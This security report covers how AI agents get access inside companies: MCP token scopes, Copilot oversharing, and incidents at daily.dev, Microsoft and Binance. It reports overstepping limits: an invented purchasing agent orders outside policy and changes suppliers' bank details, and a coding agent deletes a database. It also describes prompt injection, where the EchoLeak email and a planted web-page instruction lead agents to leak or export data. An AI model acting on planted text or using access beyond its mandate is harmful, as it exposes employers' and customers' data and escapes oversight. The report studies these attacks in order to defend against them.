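The agents did worse with their own skills than with none. When Li and colleagues examined a small set of runs, they found that agents often never opened the files they had been given. In other runs, writing the skill used up effort needed for the task, or the skill contained a confident mistake. One skill stated that a 3D scan used millimetres, and the agent's answer for the object's mass came out wrong by a factor of about a thousand. (The testers later changed the marking to accept millimetres as well, so the instructions may have been ambiguous.)

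Smith has one advantage over the agents in the experiment, which had to write their skills without solving the task first. It writes its skills during real work, when a colleague can correct it. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Its agents did better with skills they had created than with none, but worse than with skills written by people.

The two experiments had different results on whether skills written by an agent help at all, but human-written skills did better in both. At daily.dev, a person who knows the job could at least edit the skills that make unsupervised changes, starting with the spam search. Removing unneeded skills may help too. In *SkillsBench*, tasks with four or more curated skills gained about 10 percentage points from them, compared with 18 or 19 for tasks with fewer.

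### What the early release taught and what it risked

The team learned things from early use that they would probably have missed in planning. They had built Smith to answer questions about data and had not expected scheduled jobs to become so important. Nobody at the company had searched for spam every night before Smith could do it. The analyst's long conversations also revealed a weakness that a short demonstration would not have shown.

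The credential faults are a weaker argument for releasing so early. The team could have sent overlapping requests from two test accounts, one that could change code and one that could only read it. This might well have revealed the problem without putting real credentials at risk. Tests that send one request at a time would not have revealed it, however many a coding agent wrote.

A leaked credential stays usable until somebody replaces it, whereas a crash ends when the agent restarts. Copies of the credential may also remain in Slack or in logs. Shamun does not report that anyone misused a credential, or say whether the team replaced the exposed ones.

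The team could have released Smith on the same day with much less access. With read-only accounts and a few less sensitive databases, it would still have learned what colleagues asked for, how long their conversations became and where the software hung. Smith needs permission to make changes in order to moderate spam, but the team could have added that later, once the credentials stayed separate. OpenAI also showed Kepler to colleagues while its answers were still poor, but let it make changes only in a temporary area.

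The case for daily.dev's approach is that Smith's users were colleagues who presumably trusted each other. That makes deliberate misuse less likely, but it doesn't prevent accidents or protect against planted text. According to OpenClaw's documentation, most failures of such assistants are ordinary cases in which "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

Shamun says the team has no proof that Smith can't extend its own access in a way they haven't imagined. They have only several layers of protection and the fact that they haven't seen it happen. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if an agent completes 1,000 independent requests without a particular failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of requests). At 100 requests a day, that would allow a failure every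 three or four days, and the calculation assumes that someone would notice each one. As of early December 2026, daily.dev does not appear to have published a follow-up on whether the repairs have held.

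## How the Model Context Protocol gives an agent limited access

daily.dev had to write its own code to give each of Smith's commands the right credential. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard behind Imprint's internal server, includes a common method for doing this. The agent gives each system an access token that works only on that system. The token can identify the employee, limit what the agent may do and expire within minutes.

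### Application, client and server

Without a standard, a company may have to write a separate connection for every pair of agent and system, because agents differ in how they call tools and systems differ in how they accept requests. Five agents and eight systems could need 40 connections, and a change to the ticket system could break five of them. With MCP, engineers write one component for each agent and one for each system, for a total of 13.

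An MCP connection has three parts. The application is the program the employee uses, such as Claude or the code editor Visual Studio Code. A client inside the application handles communication with one server. The server is a program that sits between the client and a company system, lists the tools it offers and carries out calls to them. For the sales manager who asked how many customers cancelled last month, a server might offer a tool called `count_cancellations` that takes a month as input.

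MCP standardises the messages but not the meaning of the data behind them. Kepler would still have to choose the right table.

Using MCP does not guarantee limited access. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (28 July 2026), which sets out the current rules, makes authorisation optional. Its authorisation method covers only servers that the client contacts over HTTP, the protocol of the web. A server that runs as a program on the employee's own computer takes its credentials from that computer, and these may include a powerful key that never expires.

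### One authorised request

MCP's method builds on OAuth, the standard that daily.dev's staff use to link their GitHub accounts to Smith. Suppose the sales manager, Mia, works for a company that uses an optional extension for approving connections centrally. Her question leads to these steps:

1. Mia signs in to the agent's application through the company's identity provider, the service that manages staff accounts and logins. The provider gives the application a signed statement of who she is.
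2. The client contacts the cancellations server without a token. The server refuses and names the scope it requires, `cancellations:read`. Its reply also leads the client to the authorisation server, a service that issues tokens for it.
3. The client asks the identity provider for permission to connect on Mia's behalf. If company policy allows this, the provider returns a signed grant for that authorisation server.
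4. The client exchanges the grant for an access token. The token works only on the cancellations server, carries the scope `cancellations:read` and lasts ten minutes.
5. The client sends the tool call with the token attached. The server checks that the token is genuine, current, intended for this server and sufficient for the call, and only then queries the database.

The client must attach the token to every request, so the server can repeat these checks each time, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. The server rejects expired tokens. If a valid token lacks a scope the request needs, the server can name the missing scope and the client can ask for a new token.

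The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, compares the authorisation server to a passport office and the MCP server to a bouncer. The authorisation server establishes who someone is and what access they have, while the MCP server decides whether to let them in and may still refuse someone with a valid passport.

### What the token contains

A common format is the JSON Web Token, a signed list of named fields. If anyone alters a field, the signature no longer matches and the server should reject the token. This invented token is for Mia's request, which she made at 10:00:

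| Field and value | If it is missing | If it is too wide |
|---|---|---|
| User: `sub` = `mia` | The server cannot apply Mia's own permissions | A shared name such as `sales-team` hides who asked |
| Agent: `act` = `sales-agent` | The logs suggest that Mia acted herself | One name for all agents hides which of them acted |
| Intended server: `aud` = `cancellations.example.com` | A careless server may accept a token meant for another system | A stolen token works on every system it lists |
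| Scope: `scope` = `cancellations:read` | The server has no stated limit to enforce | `cancellations:*` could let a misled agent delete records |
| Expiry: `exp` = 10:10 | A leaked copy works until someone cancels it | A one-year lifetime gives a thief up to a year |

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists relying on the scope alone as a common mistake. The scope lets the agent read cancellations, but Mia may have permission to see only those in her region, so the server should look up her permissions too. The agent can then read only what both its own grant and Mia's permissions allow.

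If the token leaks as soon as Mia's client receives it, a thief can use it for only ten minutes. However, the authorisation server may also issue a refresh token, which lets the client get new access tokens without asking Mia again. A thief who steals the refresh token can keep renewing access. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires tokens to be stored securely. For clients that cannot keep a secret, such as many desktop applications, it also requires authorisation servers to replace refresh tokens regularly.

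An ordinary access token works for anyone who holds a copy. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends a standard that ties the token to a cryptographic key held by the client. A thief would then need the key as well as the token.

### Why a server may not pass the token on

Mia now asks how much revenue the company lost through the cancellations, so the cancellations server needs figures from the billing system. The server must use a separate token from billing's own authorisation server. Forwarding Mia's token would be easiest, but MCP forbids it.

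One reason to limit each token to a single server is to contain a break-in. If eight servers all accepted each other's tokens, an attacker who took over the weakest could collect employees' tokens there and try them on the other seven. A token intended for one server won't work on the others, provided that they check which server it was issued for.

Forwarding can also let a client bypass a server's controls. The cancellations server might limit the number of requests or block bulk exports, but if billing accepted the same token, a client could go to billing directly. The logs would become less reliable too, because billing might record a request as coming from Mia's client when the cancellations server had sent it. Billing could also become a confused deputy if it relied on the cancellations server to check tokens.

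This rule does not forbid pass-through access, despite the similar name. The agent just needs a separate token for each system.

The rule does not specify whose permissions the second token carries. If the token represents only the cancellations server, the request reaches billing under a service account, without identifying Mia as the person asking. Only the code in the cancellations server then prevents the agent from showing her invoices she has no right to see.

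### Recording both the employee and the agent

Token exchange, defined in the internet standard RFC 8693, can keep Mia's identity attached to the request. The cancellations server sends her token and proof of its own identity to an authorisation server that billing trusts. It receives a new token for billing, perhaps with the scope `invoices:read`. The `sub` field still identifies Mia, and the `act` field identifies the program acting for her.

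The `act` field can also list earlier actors. Here it would name the cancellations server as the current actor and, nested inside that entry, the sales agent that called it. The standard treats the earlier names as information only, so billing should base its decision on Mia and the current actor. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a post on a security blog, points out that nobody yet enforces the whole chain.

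In Darinor's example, an agent follows an instruction planted in a web page and exports a customer list at two in the morning, and the logs record only the employee's name. Adding the agent's name to the token would not by itself stop the export, but it would let the company set stricter rules for agents, such as a ban on bulk exports whenever the token has an `act` field.

Companies have to choose to include both the employee and the agent in the token, because token exchange can also produce a token that names only the employee, and MCP's core authorisation rules do not require the agent field. Darinor writes that most agent software still uses the employee's identity alone, though the post gives no figures. Red Hat's demonstration, in which the token identified both Bob and his agent, shows that including both is practical.

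### Central approval and separate consent

Without the extension, Mia would have to approve the connection herself. The client would open a browser, where she would sign in to the authorisation server and agree to the scopes on a consent screen. If 200 employees each connected to ten servers, they would have to approve 2,000 connections in total.

The extension, called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, moves the decision to the employer's identity provider. It became stable in June 2026, according to *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026) by WorkOS, which sells login software. An administrator approves a server once, and employees' applications can then connect to it without consent screens. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the administrator can also control which scopes people receive. For example, the sales team might get permission to read invoices, while finance could also edit them.

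| | Separate consent | Central approval |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Each employee, for each server | An administrator, for a group |
| What the employee sees | A consent screen | Only the company sign-in |
| When someone leaves | The company may have to find and cancel each connection | Closing one account stops new grants, but existing tokens may work until they expire |
| Effect of a mistaken approval | Usually one person's access | Possibly the whole group's access |

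The service receiving the request still controls its own access tokens, according to Atlassian, which makes Jira and supports the extension. The service's authorisation server can therefore refuse a connection that the employer has approved through its identity provider.

The Model Context Protocol documentation describes individual consent as ideal for consumer applications because it lets people control who uses their data. At work, most data belongs to the company, so central approval is more appropriate. This is less clear for an employee's mailbox, which central approval could let an agent read without giving the employee a chance to refuse. A company might therefore keep individual consent for personal mailboxes and calendars.

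Support for the extension is still limited. The Model Context Protocol launch post names one identity provider, Okta, and lists Anthropic's applications and Visual Studio Code as supporting it. Seven services, including Asana, Figma and Linear, supported it at launch, and Slack was working on it. InfoQ (2026) called the launch a "meaningful but still partial step". It also cited the writer Ehsan Hosseini's point that central approval controls which applications may connect to which servers, but not each action they take once connected.

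### Permitted actions that nobody asked for

A valid token shows that an agent is allowed to do something, but not that the employee asked for it. An agent at Archestra, which makes software for connecting agents to company systems, illustrates the problem. *We fix small bugs by dropping a 🦀 in Slack* (Orlando, 2026) describes how staff start the agent by adding a crab emoji to a bug report, after which it works unsupervised on its own virtual machine. Its tools for internal data are read-only and use the credentials of the person who made the request.

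These limits control what the agent can read but not where it can send the information. The agent also has web access and can push code to GitHub, where the company's main repository is public. It could copy a customer's name from Slack into a public description of its work without exceeding its permissions. The prompt includes an instruction not to do this, but Orlando does not consider a prompt a reliable control.

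Archestra responded by tracking what the agent has read. Each session starts without restrictions. Once the agent reads from an internal source, software marks the session as internal and blocks it from publishing anything without an authorised review. For much the same reason, Nora loses some of its write tools after reading sensitive data. Archestra's method depends on recognising every internal source, so a model assesses commands that the written rules don't cover. The software is still a preview, and Orlando gives no figures on how many leaks it catches or how much harmless work it blocks.

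Companies can also prevent an agent from taking the most consequential step on its own. *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?* (Stevens, 2026), by the consultant Andrew Stevens, describes a design in which the software behind the agent sends an email only after approval. A misled agent could still draft a harmful message but could not send it alone.

### Scopes wider than the task

Mia's first question needs one number for one month, but `cancellations:read` could give the agent access to every cancellation record she is allowed to see. MCP's main remedy is to start with a small scope and add others when the agent needs them. If Mia later asks the agent to correct a record, the server can refuse the first attempt and specify the extra scope required.

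In long conversations, this method can leave an agent with more access than it needs. When the client requests a token with a new scope, it also requests the scopes it already had, so that earlier tasks keep working. An agent that needed to edit one record may therefore keep permission to edit for the rest of the conversation. The company can avoid this by using a separate token for the edit and discarding it afterwards.

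Clients may also request too much access at the start. If the server's first refusal does not specify a scope, the client requests all the scopes that the server advertises. Under MCP's guidance, servers should advertise only a basic set, but if a server's developers listed every scope, these clients would request broad tokens.

More precise permissions are available. NIST's August post recommends Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth that can describe a particular action in detail, such as reading one month's cancellations. Another standard, AuthZEN, lets a server send each decision to a separate policy service. Both can enforce a separate limit for each task, but someone has to decide first what that limit should be.

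It is often simpler to narrow the tool. If `count_cancellations` returns only a total, a misled agent cannot use it to read customers' names, even with a scope that would allow this. But Mia could not then ask which customers had left unless the company added another tool.

### Scheduled jobs

A nightly cancellations report would have to run without Mia there to sign in. The client could use a refresh token from her last login to keep acting for her. This preserves her permissions, but makes the report depend on her employment and login. The report may also fail without warning, because MCP does not guarantee that the authorisation server will issue a refresh token.

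Alternatively, the job can act under its own identity, with only the access the company has granted it. If it turns out to need another scope, nobody is present to approve it, and MCP lets the client stop immediately. Stopping may mean that a report is missing the next morning, but that is usually better than letting the job widen its own access.

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) gives an invented example in which a team in a hurry lets an unattended purchasing agent use an existing service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has ordered items outside company policy, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. Bradshaw recommends giving every agent a named sponsor, a limited mandate and an explicit statement of what it may do alone.

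A sponsor cannot stop a bad order at night, so software has to enforce the mandate. The purchasing system could cap the value of each order, accept only approved suppliers and prevent the agent from editing bank details. The agent could prepare larger orders overnight for an employee to place in the morning.

An agent can use different identities for different tasks. Stevens chooses the identity separately for each MCP server, using the employee's authority for one query and the agent's own identity for BigQuery. A company could use Mia's permissions when she asks a question and a separate, read-only identity for the nightly report.

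### Approvals that nobody reads

Narrow scopes and extra checks can lead to more requests for approval. In its August post, NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which employees click "allow" just to keep the agent working. It compares this to an attack in which someone sends repeated login prompts until the victim accepts one. An employee who receives 20 requests each working day will see about 5,000 a year. If one in 1,000 is harmful, the employee has to spot five harmful requests among those 5,000.

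Central approval removes many routine requests. MCP's security guidance also recommends that a server ask for related scopes together, which reduces interruptions but gives the token more access. NIST describes another approach, "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of actions in advance. This saves time, but it protects the company only if software stops the agent from departing from the plan. Individual prompts are then most useful for actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments, and should show exactly what the agent will do.

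Some MCP servers connect to an outside service under one fixed ID, and the service may use a browser cookie to remember that Mia has approved that ID. An attacker can register a malicious client with the MCP server and persuade Mia to click a link. The outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, so Mia has no chance to refuse, however careful she is. The attacker then receives a code they can exchange for access as Mia. MCP therefore requires such servers to get Mia's consent for each new client before they contact the outside service.

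MCP also has a feature called elicitation, which lets a server request more information from the user during a task. A server might use it to find out which month to count, but a malicious server could use it to request a password. NIST notes that the protocol warns against using elicitation for sensitive information.

### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST is planning a practical guide to these problems. Its February 2026 concept paper, by Booth and colleagues, proposed building example systems from commercial products and explaining how they work. The paper lists MCP and OAuth among the standards under consideration. Its questions include how one party should delegate authority to an agent and how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, which an ordinary access token does not record.

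The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November talk. In its August post, NIST drew on those responses to warn against shared logins, long-lived keys and broad permissions. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. A second post on agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October.

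The project is still at an early stage. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has published a summary of the comments and accepts feedback continuously, but it has not yet drafted the project description that would set out what it will build. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI".

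## Microsoft 365 Copilot: when employees' own permissions are too wide

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that works inside Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams. Like OpenAI's Kepler, it uses pass-through access, but it covers most of what a company's staff write to each other, including email. Customers were paying for about 15 million Copilot seats in February 2026, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), so a weakness in pass-through access affects many workplaces.

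### How Copilot finds an answer

Suppose an employee asks Copilot what the company has agreed with a supplier. According to Microsoft, Copilot first searches the company's data through Microsoft Graph, the interface that connects programs to Microsoft 365. It may find an email, a chat and a contract, and it gives the relevant text to a language model along with the question. Microsoft calls this retrieval "grounding".

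Copilot searches only what the signed-in employee may open. Two people can therefore get different answers to the same question, for example when one can read a contract and the other can read only the announcement.

The current version of Copilot also uses Work IQ, which connects information from emails, meetings, files and business applications to work out whom an employee works with and what matters to them now. It is on by default for employees with the paid licence. They can switch it off when a question needs no company data, but this doesn't protect the company from a curious employee, who can leave it on.

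### The argument for pass-through access

The case for this design has two premises:

1. Existing permissions are correct, so each employee can open only what they ought to see.
2. Copilot adds no access, because it can reach only what the employee can already open.

The conclusion is that Copilot adds no exposure. Nobody learns anything from it that the company meant to keep from them.

The argument is appealing in practice. Unlike Abnormal with Nora, a company using Copilot doesn't have to write a second set of access rules for its AI assistant, and when someone loses access to a folder, Copilot can no longer access it for them either. Microsoft's documentation also clearly supports the second premise.

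The first premise is the customer's responsibility. In earlier documentation, Microsoft told customers that it was important to use the permission settings in services such as SharePoint, where teams store and share files, to give the right people access to the right content. Permissions tend to widen over time. For example, a manager might open a folder to the whole company for one project and never close it, or an employee might change teams and keep the old team's access. Microsoft now advises administrators to look for problems such as SharePoint sites with very large audiences, sites with no owner, and files whose permissions no longer match their folder's.

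Companies gave employees overly wide permissions long before Copilot, but Copilot adds to the exposure by making files easier to find. Before Copilot, an employee had to know that a file existed or guess the words in it. The consultancy EPC Group makes the same point, noting that Copilot can summarise everything the user can reach. A headline in the trade publication Petri, *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did*, is a fair account of where the fault began, but it leaves out this added exposure.

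NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, guidance for health and care organisations, warns that Copilot may show staff data that they should not have, or that they "previously did not know they had access to". Some of these organisations share one Microsoft system, so Copilot may show staff at one organisation a file that another has left public. Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks organisations encounter when they deploy Copilot.

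If the first premise is false, the second guarantees only that Copilot will follow the mistaken permissions exactly.

### A salary spreadsheet behind an old link

Priya works in HR at an invented company with 1,000 employees. In 2022 she made a workbook called `Planning_v3_final`, with the travel budget on the first sheet and every employee's salary on the last. She wanted comments from five directors and shared it with a link that worked for anyone in the company, because that was quickest. One director forwarded the link to all the managers, and 200 people opened it to check their travel budgets without looking at the last sheet.

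Four years later Tom, one of the 200, asks Copilot how his pay compares with that of other regional managers. The file name contains neither "pay" nor "salary", but Copilot can match the meaning of his question to the contents of the workbook. It lists his colleagues' salaries and links to the file. Even if Tom had only asked for help preparing for a meeting with one of those colleagues, the answer might have included that colleague's salary.

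The number of people who can open the workbook has not changed. Suppose that before Copilot each of the 200 had a 0.5% chance per year of coming across the salaries. On average, one person a year would have found them. If questions in plain language raise that chance to 10%, the figure is 20 people a year. (The percentages are invented.)

How a file is shared also affects who can find it through Copilot. A company-wide link in SharePoint generally gives people access only once they have opened it, so the other 800 employees would not find the workbook. If Priya had shared it with the built-in group "Everyone except external users", all 1,000 could have found it.

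### How common oversharing is

Microsoft says oversharing is one of the most common risks but gives no figures, so a company can't use the statement to estimate the size of its own problem. Microsoft's administration tools can list widely shared sites and files. Some of these, such as the holiday policy, are meant to be open to everyone, so the list doesn't show which ones were shared by mistake.

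A company could get a better estimate by checking a random sample. Suppose it has 400,000 files open to all staff, picks 200 at random and asks someone who knows each file whether it should be open. If 12 should not be, the estimated error rate is 6%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. That would mean roughly 24,000 overshared files, and plausibly between 11,000 and 37,000. Many would be harmless, so it makes sense to start with those that contain personal or financial data.

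### The remedies and what they cost

Microsoft recommends finding the riskiest sites, hiding them from Copilot for the time being, correcting their permissions and then lifting the temporary restrictions.

Of these steps, only correcting permissions makes the first premise true. An administrator asks each site's owner to review who has access, and the owner removes groups and links that are too wide. In Priya's case, deleting one link would solve the problem once somebody found it. The work mostly takes people's time. According to EPC Group, administrators can request reviews for up to 1,000 sites a month from one of Microsoft's reports, and have to write scripts to request more. Without scripts, a company with 6,000 sites to review would need six months. It would also have to find owners for the sites that have none. EPC Group considers individual files shared with everyone the hardest problem,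 presumably because the site around such a file can look properly restricted.

Employees will make new mistakes unless the company also changes how they share. Administrators can restrict company-wide links and groups, but this makes more work for people who have a good reason to share widely.

Hiding a site is much faster. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* describes a setting that keeps a site's files out of Copilot's searches and the company-wide search. The setting doesn't change permissions, so Tom could still open the workbook from the old link. People can also still find files they own or have used recently. On a site with more than 500,000 items, the change may take over a week to take full effect. The setting doesn't work on OneDrive, where employees keep their own files, so it wouldn't help if Priya had stored the workbook there.

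Microsoft warns that hiding too many sites can make Copilot's results inaccurate or incomplete. If the company hid the whole HR site because of one workbook, Copilot would also lose access to the site's pages on parental leave and might answer questions about leave badly.

Sensitivity labels offer finer control because they apply to individual files and emails. The company can attach protections to a label such as "Confidential". If the label encrypts a file, Copilot can summarise it only for employees who have the right to extract its contents as well as view them. The company can also write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that stops Copilot from using the contents of anything with a given label, even for employees who are allowed to read it.

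Microsoft documents several gaps in this rule. It does not cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025. A labelled file can still appear among an answer's sources, and a file name such as "Redundancies March" could reveal a lot. Changes to the rule can take up to four hours to apply.

The rule also works only if the file is labelled. Software can add labels automatically, but Office365ITPros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025) points out that it could do so only for Office files and PDFs, not meeting recordings. The rule blocks legitimate uses as well as harmful ones. If HR labelled the salary workbook, HR staff could no longer ask Copilot to analyse it.

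The last remedy is to introduce Copilot in stages. Microsoft describes an optional pilot, then a wider deployment, then continuing checks. A pilot limits how many people can find overshared files through Copilot while the company is still looking for them, but everyone else has to wait for the product.

A small pilot will find only some of the problems. If the invented company picks 20 employees at random, there is a 99% chance that at least one can open Priya's workbook, because 200 of the 1,000 employees can. For a file mistakenly shared with only five people, the chance is about 10%. Someone with access also has to ask a question that brings the file up. The company could improve its chances by giving the group a list of questions about pay, dismissals and passwords, and a simple way to report what they find.

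### EchoLeak: an outsider's text and an employee's access

All these remedies concern what employees can see. A flaw called EchoLeak could let someone outside the company get at its data even if every file permission was correct.

Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reported that the AI security company Aim Security had discovered a flaw in Copilot. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions for Copilot. When Copilot read the email, it could follow those instructions, collect sensitive material from the employee's files and messages, and expose it to the attacker, all without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, and TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives its severity score as 9.3 out of 10.

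Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft tried a fix in April but found related problems in May, and Aim waited for the full repair before publishing in June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was very long for such a repair, partly because the flaw was new and it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. Microsoft made the repair on its own systems, so customers had nothing to install, and said the flaw had not affected any of them.

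EchoLeak was a case of prompt injection, with Copilot as the confused deputy. The sender had no right to read the company's files, but the sender's text could direct Copilot, which had the employee's access to them. The argument for pass-through access is based only on the permissions of the person who asks the question, and leaves out everyone whose writing Copilot reads while answering.

Narrower permissions would still have helped, because an attacker could take only what the employee could reach. An employee with access to 500 files is a less valuable target than one with access to 50,000, most of them left open by mistake. But employees need access to some files to do their jobs, so permissions alone could not have fixed the vulnerability.

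Gruss blamed agents' failure to clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data, the weakness behind prompt injection in general. Fixing EchoLeak did not end that problem. Microsoft's notice *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (June 2026) records another flaw that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information through Copilot. Microsoft classed it as command injection, as it had EchoLeak.

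Microsoft has since released a preview feature that lets administrators keep some untrusted text out of Copilot by stopping it from using emails sent from outside the company. Employees can still read those emails. The software checks only the sender's domain (the part of the address after the @ sign), so it doesn't have to recognise malicious instructions, which is hard to do reliably. However, an outside email forwarded by a colleague would presumably pass the check. The feature would also be a poor fit for a sales team, whose members may want Copilot mainly to summarise emails from customers.

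### The confidential email fault

In early 2026 the DLP rule itself failed. Some companies had used it to block Copilot from using emails labelled confidential, but Copilot still summarised those in an employee's Sent Items or Drafts folder. In a notice to customers, quoted by Office365ITPros, Microsoft blamed a "code issue". Emails in other folders do not appear to have been affected.

The fault dates to at least 21 January. The Stack, a technology news site that saw Microsoft's notices, could not establish whether that was when an update broke the rule or when customers first complained. Microsoft logged the problem on 3 February, began deploying a fix within three hours, and was still monitoring the fix on 19 February. In its first notice, Microsoft described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", and The Stack suggests that this mild wording may be why few people noticed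 it for two weeks.

In ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, a Microsoft spokesperson said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren’t already authorized to see". That is plausible, because the employees had written the emails themselves. By the argument for pass-through access, nothing had gone wrong, because the permissions were correct and Copilot added no access.

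The companies, however, had asked to keep certain text out of an AI system even when the employee using it could read that text. One reason is that people reuse what Copilot writes. Suppose a lawyer has drafted a confidential email about a takeover and later asks Copilot to summarise her week for a team update. If the summary mentions the takeover and she doesn't notice, she may send the news to 30 colleagues. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's question about whether sensitive information had spread within organisations in ways like this.

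Microsoft also said that its data protection policies had "remained intact". The companies' settings may well have been unchanged, but Copilot did not apply them to those two folders.

### Testing each control separately

A company that fixed its permissions and stopped there would have prevented only one of these three problems.

| Control | Salary workbook | EchoLeak | Confidential email fault |
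|---|---|---|---|
| Correct permissions | Prevents the exposure | Limits what an attacker can take | No effect |
| DLP rule for labelled items | Keeps the salaries out of answers, if someone has labelled the file | Should keep the contents of labelled items out of reach | This was the control that failed |
| Blocking emails from outside | No effect | Closes the direct route, but perhaps not forwarded messages | No effect |

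Customers can test Copilot's behaviour even though they can't inspect its code. Tony Redmond of Office365ITPros sent a message about a fictitious "Project Bunny", labelled it confidential and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the contents. The fix had already reached his system, so the test confirmed that the fix worked. If a company had run the same test every Monday, with a labelled message in each mail folder, it could have found the fault by 26 January, eight days before Microsoft logged it.

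Similar tests would work for the other controls. An administrator could put a file of invented salaries on a hidden site and ask Copilot about it from an ordinary employee's account, or send a harmless message from an outside address and check that Copilot leaves it out of a summary. Redmond thought Microsoft should have caught the email fault in its own testing, since the Sent Items folder is an obvious place to check.

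## Three failures of over-wide access in 2026

Microsoft said that EchoLeak had not affected any of its customers. In October 2026, however, thieves stole about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, partly by using one of its own AI tools. Two smaller failures that year involved no attacker. An executive's finance agent posted his bank details where his colleagues could read them, and a coding agent deleted a company's database.

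### Binance: from one engineer's computer to the wallets

Binance published an incident report on 3 November. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises it in detail, and *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds how long the transfers went on. The incident involved the computers of three engineers, who are labelled A, B and C in the table, as Binance did. A and C worked on the company's wallets, which hold its cryptocurrency.

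| Date | Event | What the attackers gained |
|---|---|---|
| June | A downloads a program that the attackers have tampered with | Knowledge of A's role and colleagues; Binance replaces the computer and A's credentials |
| September | B, who is looking for a new job, runs a fake employer's coding test on a work computer | Control of B's computer |
| 20 October | The attackers use B's computer and an internal AI tool | Control of A's and C's computers, and a token on A's for starting new programs on Binance's systems |
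| 29 October, 17:15 to 19:56 | From C's computer, they use A's credentials to start a program | Access to the service that authorises transfers from the wallets |
| 29 October, 20:05 to 23:56 | They transfer cryptocurrency to their own addresses | About $6.34 billion |

In the first four minutes of transfers, the attackers took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets. Binance suspended withdrawals, but this could not stop all the transfers. Its staff had to devise new procedures for cancelling the permissions the attackers had obtained. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. Binance promised to cover customers' losses, and according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), it had replaced 98% of the affected assets by 31 October. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking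 group, and North Korea denied the accusation.

Only the step on 20 October is known to have involved the AI tool. According to Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, the tool helped the attackers take over two developers' systems, and nine days later they reached the wallets with stolen credentials. She writes less precisely in her opening sentence that the attackers used the tool to take control of the wallets. Binance's first statement, its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, mentioned an engineer's laptop but no AI tool.

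None of these accounts explains what the tool was for or whose permissions it used, so outsiders can't tell exactly what it could reach. It evidently gave someone at B's computer a way to take over two colleagues' machines. The tool may have had wide access of its own, which would make it a confused deputy, or it may have used pass-through access when B's own permissions were too wide. Muncaster reports that Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. This suggests that the company found fault with the controls, though companies often rebuild anything an attacker has touched.

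### What Binance has said about the cause

Yi He, Binance's co-chief executive, said on 28 November that the company had loosened some permissions during the year's push to adopt AI. Binance would now limit employees to the information their jobs require and had invited three outside security companies to audit it, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026).

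A day later, InternetUA published a stronger version of her remarks in *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* ("Binance linked the $6.3 billion hack to excessive permissions for AI", 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Yahoo Finance report. In this version, she said the theft may have been connected to overly wide access granted when the company introduced its internal AI tools. The final technical cause had still not been established, according to the article.

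Binance's admission that it loosened permissions is good evidence, because it embarrasses the company. The link to the theft is much weaker, since it rests on a secondhand summary and the word "may", and EconoTimes does not report it. The two articles may also describe different changes, one to what employees could see and the other to what the AI tools could do, although under pass-through access the first would have caused the second.

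Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the AI tool was the only new thing about the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other elements, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an "over-broad deployment permission", and says none of them needed a model. He also says security specialists have spent years asking what hackers can do with AI but have rarely asked what hackers can do with the AI their victims use. Cybore sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal has a commercial interest in attacks that involve fake interviews, but his reading fits the published order of events.

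It also leaves open how much the tool mattered. The attackers had already got into A's computer once, in June, without the tool. Without it, they might still have found another way back in, but taken longer.

### One limit that might have stopped the theft

The best place for a limit was probably the last step before the wallets, the service that authorised transfers. Binance could have required a second person to approve any new program that could reach that service, so that a stolen token alone would not have been enough to get to the wallets.

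The attackers controlled the computers of two wallet engineers, so if C could approve A's request by clicking a button on a laptop, they could have made the request and approved it themselves. The approval would have to come from something they did not control, such as a physical security key or the device of someone outside the wallet team. A short-lived token would have helped less, because the attackers still had A's computer and could have waited there for a new one.

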